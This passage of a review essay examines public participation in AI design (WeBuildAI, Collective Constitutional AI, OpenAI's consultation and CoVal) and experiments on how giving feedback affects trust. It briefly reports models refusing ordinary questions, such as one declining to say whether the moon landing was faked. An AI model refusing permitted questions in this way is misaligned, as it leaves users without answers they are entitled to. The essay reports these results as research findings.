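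| Training the model | They learn what the model aims for | Developers adjust it to the setting |
| Designing the interface | They learn what an output does and does not mean | The screen shows what people need to interpret an output |
| Auditing | They learn how often the system fails, and how | Developers hear about unacceptable outputs |
| Deciding whether to adopt it | They learn its risks and its effects on the organisation | None listed |

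These are possibilities, because the review did not measure whether any of the systems improved. Trust increases mainly among the people who take part, and may increase among the wider public only indirectly. Whether participation makes a system more trustworthy depends on what developers do next, which helps to explain why Magana Arango and Shilton consider that link unproven.

Leaving the cell in the last row empty seems too pessimistic. Trustworthiness depends on how a system is used, so a decision about adoption can affect it without changing the software. If patients persuade a hospital to use a chatbot for booking appointments instead of judging how urgent a chest pain is, relying on the chatbot becomes more justified.

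To show that participation improved a system, a study must compare that system with one that received as much work but no public input. Suppose a team consults patients for six months, and its tool's error rate falls from 10% to 6%. If another team spends those six months testing the same tool alone and reaches 7%, participation accounts for only one of the four percentage points of improvement. None of the following projects made quite this comparison, but some came closer than others.

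### A food charity's algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose which organisation receives each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so poorer neighbourhoods can get less food.

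Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff designed an algorithm to recommend recipients. Earlier interviews had supplied the factors to consider, such as distance, local poverty and the time since a recipient's last donation. The work then went as follows:

1. Each participant chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, and a computer learned how much weight that person gave to each factor.
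2. Participants who wanted more control set the weights themselves.
3. Each participant compared the two resulting models and picked the one that better reflected their views.
4. For every donation, all the participants' models ranked the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combined the rankings.

With three possible recipients, the Borda rule gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Here is an invented example with four participants' models.

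| Recipient | Volunteer | Donor | Food pantry | Dispatcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, in a wealthy area | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Farther away, in an average area | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Farthest away, in a poor area | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The average area wins, although only the dispatcher's model ranks it first. If only first choices counted, the wealthy area would have won with two out of four. As in this example, the Borda rule tends to favour options that most people find acceptable.

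When Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on records of past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. But the dispatchers were overworked, and an engineer who consulted no one might also have outperformed them with a program that weighed poverty against distance. The result shows that a system designed by its stakeholders can work well, but not how much of the improvement came from their involvement.

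Participation did clearly provide the weights. Testing could not have settled how many extra miles of driving are worth one more delivery to a poor neighbourhood, just as it could not have settled how strict the benefits office's software should be. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the managers' own decisions, which an engineer working alone might have copied.

The project took a year, and 15 of the 23 participants completed all the individual sessions. All but one of the participants were white. The people who ate the food did not take part, because the researchers reasoned that they knew little about how it reached them. The researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent these people's interests. This makes sense if the aim is to gather knowledge about deliveries, but it does not satisfy the argument from rights.

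### A constitution from the public

Anthropic trains its chatbot with Constitutional AI. The model compares possible answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers then train it on its choices. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues at Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write such a list. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

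Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They proposed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes.

The researchers then selected statements with broad support. Polis had divided participants into two opinion groups based on their votes, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.72, which meant about 85% support in each group if support was equal. Suppose group A has 70% of participants and group B has 30%. If 95% of A and 60% of B support a statement, 84.5% of all participants agree with it, but it fails because it scores only 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60).

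*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is not quite fair, since the smaller group could block a statement that most people wanted. But the smaller group could not get a statement adopted without strong support from the larger one. A minority spread across both groups, as disabled people might be, had no veto of its own.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They kept 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

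Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data and the number of training steps. This is a much better comparison than the one in *WeBuildAI*. The models did about equally well on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who compared the models' answers found them equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's model for harmlessness. That difference was only just statistically significant, at 22 points on the scale used for chess ratings, which is equivalent to Anthropic's model winning about 53% of comparisons.

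The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a test called BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information. For instance, if a question mentions a blind man and a sighted man and asks which one lost his keys, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

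Since both models had the same training, extra engineering work cannot explain the difference. The wording of the constitutions can, but that does not prove that the public had to write them, because Anthropic's staff could have added principles about impartiality and accessibility themselves. The public's list had also been carefully edited to remove repetition, while Anthropic's kept its duplicates. A stricter test would give a group of experts the same time and editors, and compare several constitutions from each source, because a single pair could differ by chance.

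It is also unclear which principles mattered. *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, and the bias scores might have fallen partly because the resulting model was more willing to decline to choose. On a separate test based on opinion polls, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it seemed to refuse more often.

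When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish between the values people intend a system to have, the values its developers build into it, and the values it realises in practice. The public's constitution records what people intended, and the bias test provides evidence about what training built into the model. Nobody measured whether people using such a model would be treated better in their daily lives.

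### OpenAI asks a thousand people

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each person saw between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. They did not read the Model Spec itself.

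OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it appears, because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement may come from that training. People and the model disagreed most over political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

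OpenAI turned these differences into proposals in two ways. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's reasons and drafted changes, which would not be feasible with a million participants. The researcher noticed, for instance, that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals and decided which to adopt.

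One adopted change made clear that the chatbot may write persuasive political material for a general audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. The new wording appears in the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the project, the company did not adopt two other ideas with considerable support:

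- Many participants wanted the chatbot to tailor political content to particular people. OpenAI declined because of the risk of political targeting on a large scale.
- A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and safeguards first.

The October version still restricted both. This was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

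The project compared people's opinions with a document. It did not compare an old model with an improved one, so it cannot show that ChatGPT became more trustworthy, and the refusals do not show that it became less so. Someone who asks for a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to change his vote may be pleased with the result, but the neighbour has good reason to object. Participants judged each answer separately, without considering what would happen if a political campaign sent a million such letters. A company that overrules the public on these grounds may be protecting people who had no say, or protecting itself, and outsiders cannot tell which without seeing the internal review.

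### When the public writes the tests

The consultation also produced a test that developers can use on new models. *CoVal* (2026), by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how participants ranked the answers to a request, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write their own criteria. After removing unusable entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

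One request was for help adopting a child from Guatemala using forged documents and bribes. Participants wanted the chatbot to refuse, but also to explain the legal risks and recommend an expert in Guatemalan adoption law. Two versions of GPT-5 refused, but only one met the other two criteria. A test that checked only for refusal would have scored them equally.

The Glasgow participants who audited a health tool found it much easier to name harms than to measure them. In *CoVal*, each criterion applies to a single request, which makes it easier to check. A model's score on a request depends on which criteria its answer meets and how much each one weighs. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, its weight is 12. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, its weight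 is 10. One person's criterion can therefore count for a lot, which helps if nobody else noticed the problem but also gives weight to eccentric views.

To check the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not been in the original study, to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Each person saw an earlier answer that the crowd had liked, a version rewritten to meet more of the crowd's criteria, and a version rewritten the same number of times to be more helpful and clear. The last version provided a kind of control that the other projects lacked, because both rewritten answers had received similar amounts of work.

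The higher-scoring answer won slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. Answers rewritten to meet the criteria should usually have scored higher, so people probably preferred them somewhat. However, the 60% figure also includes comparisons with the earlier answer, so it does not isolate the benefit of using the public's criteria.

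It also measures what people prefer, which is a poor guide to accuracy. The lowest score went to an internal version of GPT-5 that complies more readily with harmful requests, which suggests that the public's criteria track safety to some extent. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a higher score is not always better, because some criteria reflect the biases of the people who wrote them.

### Depth and scale

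The food charity's volunteers and donors had months to learn how the service worked and reconsider their views. Their algorithm served one organisation whose supporters broadly agreed about its purpose. OpenAI's participants saw at most 20 requests each, and its models serve people around the world who disagree about religion, politics and sex. A company could not run a year of workshops for all its users, and 23 people would be too few to represent them.

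A shallow consultation also gives a company a good reason to ignore it. OpenAI noted that people had judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence on a chatbot. If they had discussed these risks and still wanted erotica, their opinion would have been harder to dismiss. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants how a model would apply a principle and letting them debate it. As a compromise, a company could use a large survey to find the questions on which people disagree, then ask a smaller, representative group to discuss only those.

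*OpenAI x DFT* reports a trial in which 500 people, chosen to represent the American population, considered divisive subjects such as how a chatbot should respond to someone seeking advice about an abortion. The organisers compiled what they call participants' "wisest" moral intuitions into a "moral graph" for use in training, and reported that the process helped to bridge divisions. This is a promising way to look for common ground, but more discussion will not always produce agreement, and someone still has to decide which intuitions count as wise.

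A developer can also keep a record of the disagreement. For each request, *CoVal* provides a full list of criteria and a short list of up to four that are popular and compatible. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one person wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while another wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The short list omits both preferences. With the full list, a critic can remove a disputed criterion and see whether one model still scores higher than another.

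OpenAI suggests that it could eventually offer several defaults, each based on a different set of values. Suppose two equally large groups use a chatbot. In one, 80% want it to answer religious questions from within their own tradition and 20% want it to stay neutral. In the other, the percentages are reversed. A single default would suit only half of all users, whichever answer it gave, while a separate default for each group would suit 80%.

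This works for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. It cannot settle whether the chatbot should write the manipulative letter, because the neighbour has no control over the sender's settings. Such questions need one rule for everyone, and that rule should consider people who never use the chatbot.

Wikipedia offers a way to combine depth with scale. Magana Arango and Shilton describe how groups within its community work with engineers to adapt a shared automated moderation system to their needs, then audit the results. The groups can do this because they already share a purpose and know their own rules. Most people who use a chatbot at home do not belong to such a group, but a school or hospital that adopts one could ask its pupils or patients to help decide what the chatbot should do there, within limits that apply everywhere.

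## Whether giving feedback changes how far people trust a system

Asking for feedback can make people more confident in a company even if nobody reads their answers, as happened with eBay's mock-up form. But it can also lower trust. In one experiment, people who corrected an AI system's mistakes trusted it less than people who only pointed them out, even when the system seemed to be improving.

### Being heard and being ignored

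Psychologists first studied this question in groups of people. *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995) describes an experiment with existing management teams. Members thought the decision procedure was fairer and trusted their leader more when the leader considered their views and those views influenced the decision. The sense of fairness explained part of the increase in trust.

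*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) cites this experiment and a 1996 study by Van den Bos, Vermunt and Wilke, which found that people also trust a decision procedure more if they can contribute to it. According to the paper, people in both studies who gave their views and were then ignored became less trusting.

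People can react to being ignored only if they realise it has happened. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, de Vries, Jehn and Terwel surveyed 137 employees and 14 managers at a Dutch healthcare organisation about "pseudo voice", the practice of inviting opinions with no intention of considering them. Employees who suspected it spoke up less and had more conflict in their teams, though a survey cannot prove that the suspicion was the cause. The managers admitted to disregarding employees' input more often than the employees suspected. A manager can therefore get the benefits of consultation for some time without considering what employees say.

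In two experiments reported in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007) found that having a say had less effect on how people judged a procedure when they depended heavily on the authority's decision. The researchers suggest that such people assume the authority may not consider their views. If the same is true of software, a feedback form would do less to reassure someone who needs benefits to pay the rent than someone choosing a film.

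Users who write feedback on an AI system rarely know whether anyone considered it, since most never get a reply. They have to guess, and may wrongly assume that it was considered or that it was ignored.

### A forecast that people can adjust

People often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes smaller mistakes than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people a little control would change this. They asked participants to predict how real American high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, from 0 to 100, using nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, and earned more money for accurate predictions. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 points on average.

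Some participants could use the model's forecasts only as they were, while others could change them within limits. The table shows how many chose the model in two studies, one with 288 people in a laboratory and one with 816 people online.

| What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, study 1 | Chose the model, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% | Not tested |
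| Move every forecast by up to 10 points | 76% | 71% |
| Move every forecast by up to 5 points | Not tested | 71% |
| Move every forecast by up to 2 points | Not tested | 68% |

Letting people adjust the forecast by two points made the model much more popular, even though so small a change can do little to correct a forecast that is typically 17.5 points out. People seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount.

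The model forecast better than most participants did, so those who could adjust it made smaller errors on average than those who couldn't, mainly because more of them chose to use it. The adjustments themselves often made the forecasts worse.

A third study, with 818 people, tested whether the effect would last after people saw the model make errors. Participants made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. More than 80% still chose to use the model in some way. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with their method, and 30% of them then chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had already used it that way. However, this second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they hadn't seen how bad their own judgement was.

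Dietvorst and colleagues never varied the quality of the model, so their studies cannot show whether people would be as willing to use a bad one. In another experiment, they offered some people forecasts made by an earlier participant with no expertise, and said that these had the same average error as the model's. The option to adjust the forecasts raised the share of people who used the participant's from 21% to 41%, and the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%. People may therefore commit more readily to advice from any source if they can alter it.

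These participants also weren't giving feedback in the usual sense, because their changes immediately affected their own forecasts but didn't train the model. By contrast, a user's report of a chatbot's mistake might improve later versions but doesn't correct the answer she received.

### Correcting a face detector

The 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues is closer to ordinary feedback. They showed 153 people a supposed AI system that drew boxes around human faces in photographs. The researchers had drawn all the boxes by hand, including mistakes such as a box around something that wasn't a face. Each participant looked at three rounds of 30 images and said whether the system had got each image right.

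About half the participants also had to correct the mistakes by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. They told the other group that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

Nothing participants did affected the system. In each group, its accuracy over the three rounds rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in 90 images.

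Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who made corrections trusted the system less than people who made none, whether or not it improved, and gave lower estimates of its accuracy. Based on research on human groups, the researchers had expected people who made corrections to trust the system more if it improved and less if it didn't. The difference in trust was moderate. Judging by the published statistics, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had made no corrections would trust the system more about 63% of the time.

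Participants also misjudged whether the system used their input. Those who had made corrections and seen accuracy rise were more likely than those who had seen it stay constant to agree that the system used their input correctly, although it had used no one's input. Users could similarly credit a company with acting on their feedback when its product is improving for other reasons.

The experiment doesn't show that a thumbs-down button lowers trust, because both groups marked every image as right or wrong, which is much like clicking a thumb. The group that did only this trusted the system more. The other group also corrected boxes and was the only one that expected the system to learn, and either difference could have lowered its trust.

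### Three more experiments

To separate the two, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, added two new groups to the face-detection experiment and held the system's accuracy at 80%. They reused the 2020 data for the other two groups, so the test was only partly new.

| | Told that the system would learn from their answers | Told that their answers would go to researchers |
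|---|---|---|
| Marked each image right or wrong | New participants | 2020 participants |
| Also corrected the boxes | 2020 participants | New participants |

Two further experiments used a different task, in which a program classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Participants reviewed 45 passages in three rounds. One group only checked the quality of the results. A second group corrected the program's decisions and rated its choice of words, and a third also rewrote the list of words. The second and third groups believed that the program was learning from them, but its accuracy stayed at 80%. Everyone saw the passages in the same order in the first of these experiments, and the researchers varied the order in the second in case it had affected the results.

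The table compares all four experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of correcting on trust | Effect of correcting on estimated accuracy | How estimated accuracy changed when real accuracy was constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Lower | Lower | Not tested separately |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | None detected | Just short of significant | Fell |
| Textbooks, fixed order | 144 | None detected | None detected | Rose |
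| Textbooks, varied order | 94 | None detected | None detected | Rose |

Honeycutt and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 paper that when feedback has an objectively correct answer, giving it lowered both trust and perceived accuracy "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". The paper's three experiments do not support this. In the new version of the face experiment, neither the drop in trust nor the drop in perceived accuracy was statistically significant. System accuracy did not improve in any of the three experiments, so the quoted phrase can only describe the 2020 study.

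Compared with people who only marked images right or wrong, people who corrected boxes were more inclined to think the system had become worse. This was the only significant effect of correcting boxes, and it is weak evidence because it only just passed the usual threshold and the researchers compared the groups on three measures.

The new face experiment doesn't refute the old one either. It was smaller, and even if correcting boxes lowers trust as much as the 2020 results suggest, an experiment with 107 people would miss the effect about one time in three. The claim that corrections lower trust therefore depends mainly on a single experiment from 2020, which nobody has fully repeated with new participants.

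The changes over time are better supported. People looking for faces thought the system was getting worse, and people reading textbook passages thought the program was getting better, though neither system had changed. Giving feedback cannot fully explain these mistaken impressions, because they appeared across the groups. Even people who only checked the textbook program's results thought it had improved.

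### Why corrections might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable. A participant who agrees with a box moves on at once, but one who disagrees has to delete it and perhaps draw another. Suppose a round of 30 images contains six mistakes. If a participant later remembers all six but only 14 of the 24 correct images, mistakes make up 30% of what she remembers, and she will estimate the system's accuracy at 70% when it was 80%.

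None of the experiments tested participants' memory. A direct test would be to show participants the images again afterwards and ask which ones the system had got wrong. Without such a test, other explanations are possible.

Participants may have felt ignored, as research on human groups would predict. If so, people in the 2020 study who saw the system improve should have been less affected, but there was no sign that they were. In the 2026 face experiment, telling people that the system would learn from them also made no detectable difference to their trust. However, they only half believed that it used their feedback correctly, giving an average rating of 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. This doubt may explain the result, since people who don't expect the system to use their feedback won't be disappointed when it doesn't.

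Redrawing boxes is tedious, so the work may instead have annoyed people, and bored people may give lower marks to everything. Honeycutt and colleagues also mention this possibility, but their results cannot separate it from the memory explanation, because the mistakes that took more effort were also the ones people had more reason to remember. A future experiment could ask people to redraw every box, including the correct ones. The drop in trust should then shrink if memory is the cause, because correct answers would be just as memorable, and grow if tedium is the cause.

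It is less likely that the people who made corrections noticed mistakes that others overlooked, because everyone had to judge every image. The researchers also excluded the few people who misjudged more than a quarter of either the images the system got right or those it got wrong.

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that the subjectivity of the task explains why corrections did no detectable harm in the textbook experiments. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so changing the list feels like teaching the program their own judgment. Correcting a box around a face feels more like fixing a machine's mistake, because there is only one right place for the box.

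This is plausible, but the second textbook group's results count against it. These people corrected the program's decisions about whether a passage came from a history or a computer science book, a task as objective as finding a face. They did not trust the program detectably less than people who had only checked its results. The memory explanation still fits if changing a label takes too little effort to make people remember the mistake. It also fits the third group's results if people rewrote the word lists for correct decisions as well as wrong ones and so spread their effort more evenly.

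Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. Unlike the boxes around faces, the list of words also gave people some explanation of the program's decisions, which may have made the program's mistakes easier to forgive.

Control may have helped in the forecasting studies because people couldn't see the system's mistakes. They didn't know a student's true rank when they adjusted the predicted one, so each change probably felt like an improvement. In the face task, each correction confirmed that the system had failed. If this is right, asking users to correct obvious errors, such as a wrong name in a transcript, is more likely to lower their trust than letting them adjust a forecast or the style of a letter. No experiment has compared the two directly.

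All participants in Honeycutt's experiments also had to respond to every item. Users of real products usually give feedback only when they want to, and many do so because something has already gone wrong. If a survey found that users who had complained trusted a product less than other users did, the company would not know whether complaining had lowered their trust or a bad experience had led them to complain.

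### Measuring whether trust follows performance

Small differences in what people were allowed or required to do changed how much they relied on a forecasting model, and perhaps how much they trusted a face detector, though neither system's quality changed. Flattery can also raise trust without improving a system. So if a company adds a feedback button and its trust scores rise, that doesn't show that the feedback loop works. Falling scores wouldn't show that it has failed either, because users who help find faults may become more aware of them even as the developer fixes them.

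The questions researchers ask also limit what a trust score can mean. Honeycutt's participants rated how far they agreed that the system performed reliably, that its results were as good as a highly competent person's, and that they could easily follow what it did. The researchers combined these ratings into one score. But a system can be easy to follow and usually wrong, so a clearer interface could raise the score without making the system more reliable.

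Asking people to estimate a system's accuracy is better, because researchers can compare the estimates with the system's actual accuracy. They need to do this at more than one level of accuracy.

| | Estimate when the system is right 80% of the time | Estimate when it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 80% |
| Ben | 70% | 80% |

Ben's estimates are always ten points too low, but he noticed the improvement and Ana didn't. A test of the first version alone would not show this difference, and would suggest that only Ana's trust is well calibrated. In the 2020 experiment, making corrections seems to have lowered people's estimates, as with Ben, without detectably affecting how well they noticed changes.

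Participants in that experiment generally noticed when accuracy rose or fell, but their trust scores did not detectably differ between the two cases. This is partly reasonable, since everyone had seen 18 mistakes by the end. But someone deciding whether to rely on the next result has more reason to trust a system that has just been right 90% of the time than one that has just been right 70% of the time.

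How people use a system's answers is often a better measure of their trust than what they say about the system. Some researchers count how often users accept wrong answers. To judge whether users' trust is calibrated, they also need to know how often users accept right ones.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | All answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback tool | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 |
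| Tool A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 60 |
| Tool B | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 |

Both tools reduce users' overall reliance on the system. Tool A only makes people more suspicious of all answers, good or bad, so they lose the benefit of 24 good ones. Tool B helps them recognise bad answers without rejecting any more good ones. A survey of trust might show a fall in both cases and lead the company to drop both tools.

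To test whether trust responds to repairs, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups would use the original system and two a repaired version, and one group in each pair would be able to report problems. The researchers would separately measure how much better the repaired version was, using questions with known answers. If people with the reporting tool relied on both versions more than people without it, and by the same amount, the tool itself would have raised their trust. If they relied more only on the repaired version, and mainly when its answers were right, their trust would reflect the system's performance.

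Chatbots make such experiments harder because they can answer the same question differently each time, so two people in the same group may see very different numbers of mistakes. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) draw on four of their own studies of in-car assistants and image generators to warn that this variation can mislead researchers about trust. They recommend recording events such as invented facts and slow responses during each session, which would let researchers compare each person's trust with the answers that person received.

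The experiment would also need to last longer than the 11 to 24 minutes that Honeycutt's participants typically spent. Someone who reports a dangerous answer about warfarin may at first trust the company more because it asked for feedback, then trust it less a month later because it never replied. Researchers could randomly choose some participants to be told truthfully what the company did about their reports, then measure everyone's reliance on right and wrong answers again some weeks later. They could use fictional patients to avoid putting anyone at risk.
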